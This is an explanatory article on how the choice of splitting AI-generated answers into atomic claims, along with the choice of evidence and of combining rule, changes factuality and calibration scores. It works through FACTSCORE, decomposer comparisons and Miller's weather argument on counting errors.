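# How splitting answers and forecasts into atomic claims changes the measured accuracy of AI systems

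## Why one answer can have several accuracy scores

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually makes many claims in a single answer, and some may be true while others are false. A common way to score the answer's accuracy is to break the text into small statements, check each one against evidence, and combine the verdicts. Each step involves choices that can change the score substantially, even when the answer stays the same.

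Forecasts raise the same problem. "The government will fall before March and the opposition will win the election" can be scored as one prediction or two. If only one half comes true, the forecaster gets half the marks when the halves are scored separately and none when they are scored together.

### Splitting, checking and combining

An atomic claim is a statement, either true or false, that the scorer treats as a single unit of information and judges by itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) call this unit an atomic fact in *FACTSCORE*, the paper that introduced a widely used score of the same name, and define it as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". Other papers use "subclaim" or "atomic proposition" for much the same thing. The definition leaves room for interpretation, since "born in London in 1912" could count as one piece of information (a birth) or two (a place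 and a year).

First, a model or procedure called a decomposer splits the text into claims. The decomposer is typically a language model with a hand-written prompt, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025). The prompt can be as simple as the one in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), which consists of the instruction "Please decompose the following sentence into individual facts" and eight worked examples. Many pipelines then clean up the list. The filter in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, removes headings, stray fragments and anything else not worth checking.

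A verifier, which may be a person, a model or a fixed procedure, then judges whether an evidence source supports each claim. The source may be Wikipedia, web search results or a document that the user supplied, for example, and the verdict depends on which source is used. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street". A verifier using the detective stories as evidence should pass the claim, even though Holmes is fictional.

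Last comes the combining of the verdicts. Usually the score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, or factual precision. In the notation of *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), an answer with *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims has

factual precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*).

A stricter rule joins the verdicts with a logical "and". *Reasoning-CV* (2025) gives the formula *V* ← *v*₁ ∧ *v*₂ ∧ … ∧ *v*ₚ, where the verdict *V* on the whole text is "true" only if the verdicts on all *p* parts are "true". Across a set of answers, this rule yields whole-answer accuracy, the share of answers in which every counted claim is right.

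Researchers currently use both rules. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) test whether long answers stick to a supplied document, and they mark a response "not accurate" if even one informative claim is not grounded in the document. The combining step in *Project Kaleidoscope* is equally strict. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four methods to summaries, one of which scores a summary by the proportion of its claims that the evidence supports. All four split summaries into claims and check them, but they differ in how finely they split, where they look for evidence and how they reach a verdict. This general procedure is called decompose-then-verify, and two scores produced by it can measure rather different things.

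### One sentence about Alan Turing

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Alan Turing, born in London in 1912, studied at Cambridge and died in Manchester." Only the place of death is wrong. Turing died at home in Wilmslow, outside Manchester. The other details match *Turing, Alan Mathison*, Hodges's (2004) entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, which records that he was born in London on 23 June 1912 and became an undergraduate at King's College, Cambridge, in 1931.

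If the scorer treats the sentence as one claim, the score is 0 of 1, because a statement joined by "and" is false when any part of it is false. If a decomposer splits the sentence into four claims, covering the birthplace, the year of birth, the university and the place of death, three are true and the score is 3 of 4. If the decomposer also adds "Turing was born" and "Turing died", which are both true and implied by the sentence, the score rises to 5 of 6.

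The table adds one more split, which keeps the place and year of birth together. Its last column uses a different evidence source, a biography called *Alan Mathison Turing* hosted by the IEEE Computer Society, which gives Manchester as the place of death.

| Claims after splitting | Right, with Hodges as evidence | Right, with *Alan Mathison Turing* as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
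| Birth; university; place of death | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Birthplace; birth year; university; place of death | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| The same four, plus "Turing was born" and "Turing died" | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

So a sentence with one mistake can have a factual precision anywhere from 0% to 83%, or 100% if the evidence source contains the same mistake. The score also depends on the verifier. Wilmslow is close enough to Manchester that a lenient judge might accept the claim even with Hodges's entry available.

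The 83% is the oddest of these figures because its two extra claims add no information to the other four. In general, adding *k* true claims of this sort gives a score of (3 + *k*) / (4 + *k*), which approaches 100% as *k* grows, even though the error about Manchester remains. Sixteen such claims would raise the score to 95%. Lu and colleagues deliberately produced splits this fine by having a language model break single facts down further. From "The String is a collection of poetry" they obtained, among other fragments, "String exists".

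Whole-answer accuracy is zero in every row when Hodges's entry is the evidence, because any complete and faithful split of a false sentence contains at least one false claim. This all-or-nothing rule is therefore much less sensitive to the decomposer, but it gives the Turing sentence the same score as one that gets the birthplace, the year, the university and the death all wrong. Min and colleagues make the same criticism using two sample biographies, which have factual precision of 66.7% and 10.0% but both score zero under the rule.

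### A long answer and a short one

The choice of score can also change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose everyone agrees on how to split two answers to the same question into claims, and on which claims are right. The long answer makes ten claims, nine of them right, and the short answer makes three, all right.

| What the scorer counts | Long answer | Short answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
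| Share of claims right | 90% | 100% | Short |
| Number of claims right | 9 | 3 | Long |
| Wholly correct answers | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Short |

All three counts are correct, but they suit different readers. Someone who plans to check every claim may prefer the long answer, with nine true claims and one false one, while someone who will act on the answer immediately, without knowing which claim is false, has reason to prefer the short one. One way to express this disagreement is to give one point for each true claim and subtract *c* points for each false one. The long answer then scores 9 − *c* and the short answer scores 3, so the long answer wins if *c* is less than 6. A scorer who reports only the share of claims that are true doesn't have to choose *c*, but still ranks the short answer higher, which implies that the six extra true claims don't make up for the false one.

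Min and colleagues acknowledge that factual precision alone favours short answers, because a model that writes fewer facts, or often declines to answer, may score higher without being more useful. Some scores therefore also give credit for quantity. F1@K, for example, combines factual precision with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains, up to a limit *K*.

Another remedy is to list in advance the facts that a good answer must contain. Cheng and colleagues do this for questions about images. In one example, the task is to identify a locomotive and give the year it was introduced. The sample response identifies the train but gets the year wrong. It is 50% complete because it covers one of the two essential facts, and it scores zero for accuracy because it contradicts the reference answer. Under this approach, either the long or the short answer above could score higher,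 depending on which facts the question called for.

In the table, the share of correct claims and the count of wholly correct answers both favour the short answer. Over many answers, however, the two measures can rank systems differently. If a system writes ten answers of ten claims each, with exactly one error in every answer, its factual precision is 90% and its whole-answer accuracy is zero. A second system that writes eight flawless answers and two in which all ten claims are false scores 80% on both measures.

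The gap also appears in real data, though less starkly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, includes an accuracy check on 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations. The study counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100 for veracity, and 95.7% of claims did. But only 1,081 conversations, or 75%, had every claim above that threshold. The choice of threshold also made some difference, because 284 of the 545 failing claims scored exactly 50. Counting those as accurate would have raised the share of accurate claims to 97.9%.

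### When the answer comes with a probability

Models can also state how confident they are, and these statements can be measured for calibration and for how well they separate good answers from bad ones. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when it states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell its good answers from its bad ones.

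The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives an example in which an agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to an event that then happens, scoring (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. The prediction market's price implies a probability of 0.60, which scores 0.16.

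Both measures also depend on the split, because whatever the confidence was about has to be judged right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the Turing sentence as a whole a confidence of 0.75. The sentence is false, so the Brier score is 0.75² = 0.5625. If the model instead gives each of the four claims a confidence of 0.75, the three true claims score 0.0625 each and the false one scores 0.5625, for an average of 0.1875. Three of the four claims are right, which matches the 0.75 confidence, though calibration is a property of many predictions and four claims establish very little. Adding "Turing was born" and "Turing died" at the same confidence improves the average again, to about 0.146.

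A model that gives each part of a sentence a probability of 0.75 has not necessarily given the whole sentence 0.75. The whole can't be more probable than its least probable part, and it may be less probable. A reader who sees only the final average can't tell whether it came from probabilities for the parts or for the whole.

### Three meanings of "decomposition"

Researchers use "decomposition" for three separate operations. Here it means splitting a finished output to score it.

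People also decompose problems to solve them better. Cheng and colleagues include questions such as "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?", which a system can answer by first finding out that the spouse was John Lennon and then looking up where Lennon was born. This kind of decomposition happens before the answer exists and may well change it. It need not affect the scoring, because the final answer, "Liverpool", is a single claim that a decomposer would not split. The two kinds of decomposition are sometimes combined, as when a verifier breaks a difficult claim into steps to check it more reliably.

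The remaining meaning is statistical. The Murphy decomposition breaks the average Brier score of a whole set of forecasts into three components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, the analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities. Reliability, despite its name, is an error term. It measures how far the probabilities in each group lie from the frequency with which the events in that group happened. Resolution measures how far those group frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and so how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events themselves. (MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an elementary derivation with the signs reversed, so that higher scores are better.)

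For example, if a forecaster gives five events a probability of 0.8 and four happen, and gives five others a probability of 0.2 and one happens, each group's frequency matches its forecast, so reliability is 0. Half of all the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both group frequencies differ from the overall frequency by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the same breakdown for a language model's forecasts on prediction markets. The calculation uses one probability and one outcome per forecast, however many claims the forecast contains, so a prediction that two events will both happen counts as one forecast.

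## What makes a claim atomic

Philosophers and linguists have tried to define "one piece of information" more exactly than Min and colleagues. Their definitions give different counts of the claims in even a plain sentence, such as "Turing died in Wilmslow in 1954".

### Four definitions

Bertrand Russell argued in 1918 that the world consists of atomic facts. As Wanner and colleagues summarise his view, an atomic fact consists of an individual having a property or being related to other individuals, and all other facts are made up of these. A sentence that states an atomic fact is an atomic proposition, though AI researchers usually call the sentence itself an "atomic fact". A relation can hold among three things, so "Turing died in Wilmslow in 1954" could pass as one atomic proposition relating a man, a town and a year.

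Neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson, splits more finely. It treats an event as a thing in its own right and allows only predicates with one place ("was a death") or two ("happened in"). The sentence becomes

∃*e* [death(*e*) ∧ of(*e*, Turing) ∧ in(*e*, Wilmslow) ∧ in(*e*, 1954)].

In words, there was an event that was a death, was Turing's, happened in Wilmslow and happened in 1954. Wanner and colleagues combine the two theories by treating events as individuals in Russell's sense. They then write each part as an ordinary sentence. In this example, the sentences would be "Turing died", "Turing's death occurred in Wilmslow" and "Turing's death occurred in 1954".

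Databases often store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and some older methods for checking summaries extract something similar from text. The Turing sentence yields two triples, (Turing, place of death, Wilmslow) and (Turing, year of death, 1954). If an answer gets only the year wrong, it scores 0 of 1 as a single Russellian proposition, 2 of 3 under the neo-Davidsonian split and 1 of 2 as triples.

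Simple triples can fail to show which details belong to which event when the same person has two similar events. The mathematician John Nash took a bachelor's degree at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and a doctorate at Princeton. The triples (Nash, earned, bachelor's degree), (Nash, earned, doctorate), (Nash, studied at, Carnegie) and (Nash, studied at, Princeton) are all true, but an answer that swaps the two universities produces the same four triples and is scored as fully correct. The neo-Davidsonian split avoids this by treating the earning of each degree as a separate event with its own university. Another solution is to add the university to each degree triple as a qualifier.

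Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of atomism was stricter than Russell's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism*, it held that every proposition has one final analysis into elementary propositions, each true or false independently of the others. This independence condition would rule out listing "Turing died" next to "Turing's death occurred in 1954", since the second can't be true unless the first is. Wanner and colleagues drop the condition and require only that the original sentence makes each claim on the list. They drop it partly because of a problem that led Wittgenstein to abandon the theory. "This spot is red" and "this spot is blue" look elementary, but they can't both be true of a spot that has only one colour.

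That test lets many things count as claims. They split one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins by hand into 13 claims, including that he was born before taking part in the Apollo 11 mission. They wrote 21 such splits as examples for the model that does the splitting. The examples probably affect the model's splits more than any definition in the prompt does. Two of the prompts they compared had the same examples but different instructions, and produced identical splits of a test sentence about Nash.

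### Atomicity, coverage and faithfulness

Under any definition of an atomic claim, a good split makes each claim as small as possible (atomicity), includes everything in the text (coverage), and adds nothing to it (faithfulness, which Wanner and colleagues call coherence). They illustrate this with a sentence that contains some mistakes: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic."

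The table scores splits like theirs against an evidence source that describes Babbage as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer.

| Split | Claims about Babbage | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three demands | mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 |
| Fails on atomicity | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 |
| Fails on coverage | mathematician | 1 of 1 |
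| Fails on faithfulness | the four above, plus engineer and dancer | 3 of 6 |

The split with poor atomicity gives no credit for the sentence's two correct claims, and the one with poor coverage leaves out its two errors. The unfaithful split gives the right percentage only because the two claims it adds cancel out. "Engineer" is true and "dancer" is false, but neither is in the sentence.

The "engineer" example also shows that faithfulness is different from truth. Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking every claim against the original sentence and discarding those that it doesn't support. This catches claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", which one method derived from the sentence about Nash's two degrees. It doesn't improve coverage, because a filter can't restore a claim that the decomposer left out.

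Philosophers who study how close a false theory can be to the truth make the coverage demand precise. If a theory's score depends on a selection of its consequences, they require that the whole theory be recoverable from that selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that a selection of atomic sentences and their negations can fail this test. "Turing studied at Oxford or Cambridge" implies neither "Turing studied at Oxford" nor "Turing studied at Cambridge", so a strictly atomic split of it contains no claims. The decomposer must either keep the "or" sentence whole, which makes the split non-atomic, or leave it out.

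### Hard cases

Wanner and colleagues tried seven ways of splitting a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, including a split they made by hand. Only the handmade split separated the month, day and year. Separating them gives partial credit for a partly correct date, but the score depends little on how close the date is. If something happened on 30 April 1980, the answer "1 May 1980" is one day off and gets 1 of 3, because only the year matches, while "30 January 1980" is three months off and gets 2 of 3.

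The hand-made split also turns the place into two claims, that Hitchcock died in Bel-Air and that Bel-Air is in California. The second claim is true wherever Hitchcock died. An answer that names the wrong town but puts it in the right state can therefore get half marks for the place.

**Conjunctions.** The same sentence describes films that "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers". The two verbs and two objects make four claims, and none of the automatic methods produced all four. Most conjunctions can be split this way, but some describe what people did jointly. For example, Marie and Pierre Curie shared half of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. Splitting that sentence to get "Marie Curie won half of the prize" produces a false claim, because each of them received a quarter.

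Neither of the two test sentences contains a negation, but the rule for splitting one follows from logic. "The drug is neither safe nor effective" makes two claims. "The drug is not both safe and effective" makes only one, which is true if the drug is unsafe, ineffective or both. If a decomposer splits that second sentence into "The drug is not safe" and "The drug is not effective", the result is a much stronger claim than the original.

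**Causal claims.** "The bridge collapsed because its bolts had corroded" makes three claims: the bridge collapsed, the bolts had corroded, and the corrosion caused the collapse. The causal claim is atomic on the neo-Davidsonian account because causing is a relation between two events. A split that omits this claim fails on coverage. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn in *MedSNIP* that rewriting "A because B" as two separate claims can miss errors when each half is plausible but the link between them is not.

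**Chains.** Some decomposers build up a sentence step by step, so that each claim repeats an earlier one and adds a detail. The Nash sentence says that Nash showed a talent for mathematics from a young age and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. With FACTSCORE's instruction and examples, the model split it into nine claims. One is that Nash earned both degrees in mathematics, another adds the institute, and the last adds the year. The hand-made split has twelve claims and far less repetition. Suppose that the sentence had contained one mistake:

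| The mistake | Step-by-step split | Hand-made split |
|---|---|---|
| The year is wrong | 8 of 9 (89%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| The institute is wrong | 6 of 9 (67%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Nash had no master's degree | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

In the step-by-step split, the number of claims that fail because of a mistake depends on how early it enters the chain. The hand-made split reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Nash had no master's degree, the claims about its subject, institute and year fail too. Wittgenstein's independence condition would prevent these linked failures, but the claims would have to be very unlike ordinary sentences, which can rarely mention a degree's date without implying that there was a degree.

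### Choosing the grain for a purpose

Iqbal and colleagues choose the size of a claim according to how people will use the answer. They study 276 medical answers. About half respond to short questions from the public, such as whether it is safe to take Nyquil and Benadryl together. The rest respond to clinical vignettes, which are exam-style descriptions of a patient followed by a question about the diagnosis or the next step in treatment.

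For the public's questions, the prompt calls for fine splitting. "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" becomes three claims, one per side effect. Some of the resulting claims are still larger than Russell's atoms. For example, "Drug X is an antihistamine containing compound Z" stays whole. For vignettes, the default is one claim per sentence. Causal chains and sentences that list several properties stay together, but the final answer and each alternative diagnosis become separate claims.

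This is because someone worried about drowsiness can use correct information about that side effect even if the next one on the list is wrong. But the answer to a vignette usually depends on how the patient's findings connect to the recommendation.

A further step groups these claims into larger units called snippets. Annotators made the reference snippets by hand. For each claim, they asked, "do I have enough information to check whether it is medically correct?" If the answer was no, they merged the claim with its neighbours. "Option B is the correct answer" cannot be checked on its own, so it has to be merged with the sentence that names the treatment. The claim that a platelet count of 119,000 per cubic millimetre is normal stays separate because it can be checked, even though it is false. The 5,755 atomic claims became 2,524 snippets.

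With the hand-made snippets, all six language models that Iqbal and colleagues tested as verifiers got better at detecting false units. The strongest, GPT-5.4, rose from 0.321 to 0.431 on F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of false units a verifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Some of this gain should be discounted because the snippet boundaries carried some information about where the errors were. The annotators could see physicians' true-or-false labels for every claim, and their guidelines required them to keep an isolated false claim separate from neighbouring true ones. When software extracted and grouped the claims instead, GPT-5.4 kept nearly all of its gain, but four of the other five verifiers did worse than they had with atomic claims. Coarser units therefore seem to help a strong verifier on this material, but there is little evidence that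 they help weaker ones.

### Miller's weather example

People can choose the size of a claim. In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller argued that the language in which one counts errors also affects which of two answers contains more of them.

The argument came out of a debate about scientific progress. Karl Popper held that science advances through a series of false theories, each closer to the truth than the last. He defined "closer" by comparing the theories' true and false consequences. In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that under this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Tichý suggested counting mistakes about a few basic facts instead, using the weather as an example. *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example* (Paris and Vencovska, 2017) traces Miller's objection to counting to a 1974 paper.

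Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A, it is not hot, but it is rainy and windy. According to theory B, it is none of the three. A has one error and B has three.

The same weather can also be described with three different basic terms: "hot", "hot if and only if rainy" and "hot if and only if windy". An "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false. "Hot if and only if rainy" is therefore false in theory A, where it is rainy but not hot, and true in theory B, where it is neither.

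| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Rainy | yes | yes | no |
| Windy | yes | yes | no |
| *Errors in these terms* | | *1* | *3* |
| Hot | yes | no | no |
| Hot if and only if rainy | yes | no | yes |
| Hot if and only if windy | yes | no | yes |
| *Errors in these terms* | | *3* | *1* |

A's factual precision falls from 67% to zero and B's rises from zero to 67%, although neither theory has changed. Whole-answer accuracy is zero for both theories in both languages.

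The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness explains why logic alone can't exclude the new terms, even though they seem to be compounds of the old ones. Someone who grew up with a single word for "hot if and only if rainy" would have to define "rainy" as "hot if and only if" that word applies, which is just as much a compound. The new terms also meet the requirements for a good split, because every claim follows from the theory, the three together are equivalent to it, and each can be true or false independently of the others, as Wittgenstein required.

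Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. How close a theory is to the truth depends on what it claims, and not on the language in which someone states it.
2. The two weather languages can express exactly the same claims.
3. Closeness to the truth is a matter of how few errors a theory makes in the basic terms of a language.
4. Neither language's basic terms have a better title to be the ones that count.

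Whether A or B comes out closer to the truth depends on which of the two languages is used for counting. The two rankings can't both be right, so at least one premise must be false.

The choice of terms in Miller's weather example also arises in ordinary language. George IV reigned from 1820 to 1830. Answer A gives the dates as 1821 to 1831, and answer B gives 1821 to 1830. If a scorer checks the start and end of the reign, A has two errors and B has one. If the scorer checks the start and the length, A has one error, because ten years is the correct length, and B has two. If the scorer checks all three, each answer has two errors.

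### Replies to Miller

Many people's first reaction is to reject the fourth premise, because "hot", "rainy" and "windy" may pick out real features of the world while Miller's terms don't. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would tell us which properties are genuine. If some terms are privileged in this way, an error count in those terms would deserve the most ambitious reading, as a measure of how far a text is from the truth. The difficulty is knowing which terms those are. The encyclopedia entry suggests looking for evidence, such as whether a property enters into causal relations, and weighting the counts in different languages by the probability that each has the right terms. That might work for chemistry, but it is hard to see what evidence would show that the end of George IV's reign is a more genuine property than its length.

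Tichý rejected the second premise. In the original language, A differs from the truth on one basic condition, so the two are neighbours among the possible states of the weather. In Miller's language, their supposed translations differ on all three conditions and are not neighbours. If having certain neighbours is part of a possibility's identity, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Error counts would then still work within each language, but two scorers who used different basic terms would not be disagreeing about an answer's accuracy, because they would be scoring different claims. The encyclopedia entry notes that classical mechanics based on mass and position would likewise differ from classical mechanics based on mass and momentum, though physicists normally treat them as the same theory.

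Miller preferred to stop counting errors, which means giving up the third premise. *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance* (Miller, 1977) defines the distance between whole theories by the possibilities on which they disagree, so it needs no list of basic terms. A simple version that counts those possibilities shows the drawback. There are eight possible combinations of hot, rainy and windy, and only one is the truth. "Not hot" allows four wrong combinations and excludes the right one, so its distance from the truth is 5. "Not hot and not rainy" allows two wrong combinations and excludes the right one, so its distance is 3, and the second mistake has brought the theory closer to the truth. A and B, which each allow only one combination, a wrong one, are both at distance 2. Miller proves that the stronger of two comparable false theories is always closer to the truth on this kind of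 measure, and admits that there are "plenty of reasons for being unhappy" with that.

The reply that best fits the scoring of AI systems accepts Miller's conclusion and fixes a vocabulary by convention. The test's designer decides which facts matter and counts errors only in those terms. For a weather forecast, the designer might choose heat, rain and wind because people planning a walk want to know about them. The score then measures how well a system's answers match the facts on the chosen list. This justifies ranking systems on that list, provided that it is the same for all of them and was settled before the designer saw their answers, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring system is closer to the truth in general.

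Using the same decomposer for every system is not enough to meet that condition, because how it splits an answer depends on the wording. "George IV reigned from 1821 to 1831" splits into a start date and an end date, both wrong, and scores 0 of 2. "George IV reigned for ten years from 1821" implies the same dates but splits into a start date and a length. Only the length is right, so it scores 1 of 2. Asking the same questions of every answer, such as when the reign began and ended, would give both sentences the same score.

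## How the method of splitting changes a factuality score

Most scores for long answers depend on the claims the decomposer finds in each answer rather than on a fixed list of questions. Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FACTSCORE, and a year later Wanner and colleagues tested how much FACTSCORE's results depend on the decomposer.

### The FACTSCORE pipeline

FACTSCORE measures how accurately a language model writes biographies. The evaluator gives the model the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name, and splits the response into sentences. A second language model receives each sentence with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts" and several worked examples. A search program then fetches Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a verifier model labels the fact true or false based on those passages.

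The score for one biography is its factual precision, the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, with every fact weighted equally. The model's FACTSCORE is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because these mostly contain specific, objective statements, and they warn against using the score where the facts are nuanced or debatable.

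In the original study, human annotators checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI. One group corrected lists of facts that InstructGPT had drafted, and a second group marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator, so they lowered the score. The work cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built automatic verifiers. The table compares two of them with the human verdicts.

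| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FACTSCORE from human verdicts | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Estimate with LLaMA as verifier | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Estimate with ChatGPT as verifier | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

The scores are out of date, but later studies reused the automatic method. Both verifiers here read Wikipedia passages. The LLaMA version also checks how predictable the words of a fact are, and accepts the fact only if it passes both checks. Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percentage points, but that figure uses the best verifier for each system, and no single verifier came that close on all three. The LLaMA version's score was almost exactly right for ChatGPT but ten points too low for PerplexityAI.

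ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than LLaMA, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support. LLaMA made mistakes in both directions, and these largely cancelled out in the average. The comparison also provides little evidence about the splitting step, because the automatic scores used InstructGPT's draft lists and the human scores used corrected versions of the same lists.

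The team then scored 6,500 biographies of 500 other people, written by twelve language models and by human authors. Scores from the two best verifiers had a correlation of 0.99.

### Seven decomposers, one set of biographies

Wanner and colleagues took the 6,000 machine-written biographies from that collection, 500 from each of the twelve models, and varied only the method of splitting them into claims. Any difference in a model's score therefore had to come from the splitting.

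Five of the seven decomposers consist only of a prompt with worked examples. One is FACTSCORE's own prompt, and another is the same prompt with fewer examples. A third, from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, combines FACTSCORE's examples with an instruction to split the sentence "as much as possible". The WICE prompt, named after a dataset of Wikipedia claims, has different examples that are split less finely. The fifth is the team's own and uses their hand-split Russellian and neo-Davidsonian examples. The other two decomposers use a grammatical analysis of the sentence. One gives the language model this analysis along with the sentence. The other, PredPatt, extracts claims from the analysis by rule and uses the language model only to turn them into fluent English.

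The team also ran the verifier with the original sentence as evidence instead of Wikipedia, to check which claims the sentence supports. A decomposer's DecompScore is the average number of claims per biography that pass this test. The table gives averages over the twelve models.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FACTSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
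| FACTSCORE prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FACTSCORE prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WICE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The same biographies score from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on which of seven decomposers splits them into claims. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, and the other six decomposers are within 2.3 points of each other. Finer splitting doesn't consistently raise or lower the score. The decomposers with the highest and lowest DecompScores both give 33.0%, though one finds twice as many supported claims as the other. Trivial truths such as "Turing was born" raise a score only if the verifier accepts them. PredPatt turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia biography is unlikely to state, so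 the verifier may well reject it.

Average scores could all move without changing the order of the models. The next table shows part of the result for individual models.

| Model that wrote the biographies | FACTSCORE prompt | Wanner and colleagues' prompt | WICE prompt | PredPatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 51.1 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| ChatGPT | 52.2 | 48.2 | 51.4 | 36.8 |
| Alpaca 65B | 46.9 | 44.0 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
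| InstructGPT | 43.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 31.5 |
| StableLM 7B | 13.5 | 13.8 | 11.6 | 8.2 |

Four of the seven decomposers put all twelve models in the same order. The WICE prompt swaps two pairs of adjacent models, including Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT, and the FACTSCORE prompt with fewer examples swaps one pair. PredPatt moves GPT-4 from first to third. For these models, the choice among reasonable prompts affected the published percentage more than the ranking. This was partly because the models' scores were so far apart. The best model scored about four times as high as the worst, and a difference of two or three points between decomposers could reorder only models with similar scores.

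Biographies may also be easy to split. *TriQua*, a 2026 study that compares decomposers, uses two test sets: biographies and LongFact, a set of answers on subjects such as business and virology. It describes LongFact as harder to split because of its abstract concepts and complex objects.

### Whether the longest list is the best one

Wanner and colleagues argue that the best decomposer gives the most reliable estimate of a model's factual precision, and they identify the best decomposer mainly by its DecompScore, which measures how many supported claims it gets from a text. A method that gets more supported claims than another from the same text must be splitting the text more finely or leaving less out, and either one lets the verifier locate errors more exactly. On this view, the 33.0% measured with their own prompt is more reliable than the 35.3% measured with FACTSCORE's prompt.

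Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a decomposer could also lengthen its list and score very well by paraphrasing the same claims repeatedly. If it listed every claim three times, its DecompScore would triple but its factual precision would not change. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, add that splitting has no clear endpoint, since a decomposer can always go on to extract fragments such as "California exists".

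The argument also holds only if verifiers do better with smaller claims, and they don't always. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers, including a LLaMA model of the kind used in the FACTSCORE experiments, did not perform best on claims as fine as those from FACTSCORE's prompt. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into smaller facts, typically two to four, barely changed GPT-4's accuracy as a verifier and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models.

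Comparing splits with an agreed reference set would be a more direct test, but Wanner and colleagues had no such set and acknowledge that the ideal DecompScore for a passage is hard to determine. Human splits are not an obvious standard either. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences and got different numbers of claims from 66 of them, with ChatGPT producing more claims in 48 of those cases. A low DecompScore is therefore a good reason to look for omissions, but a high one is weak evidence that the resulting FACTSCORE is more accurate.

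Huang proposes replacing the single count with three measures. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the claims taken together imply the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text implies. The third measure, semantic entropy, is meant to penalise repetition. The classifier puts two claims in the same cluster *C* if either implies the other, and the measure is

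−Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*),

where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in the cluster. A decomposer that returns the sentence unsplit does perfectly on completeness and correctness but gets zero for entropy. Four unrelated claims score log 4, or about 1.39, and listing each of them twice leaves that figure unchanged.

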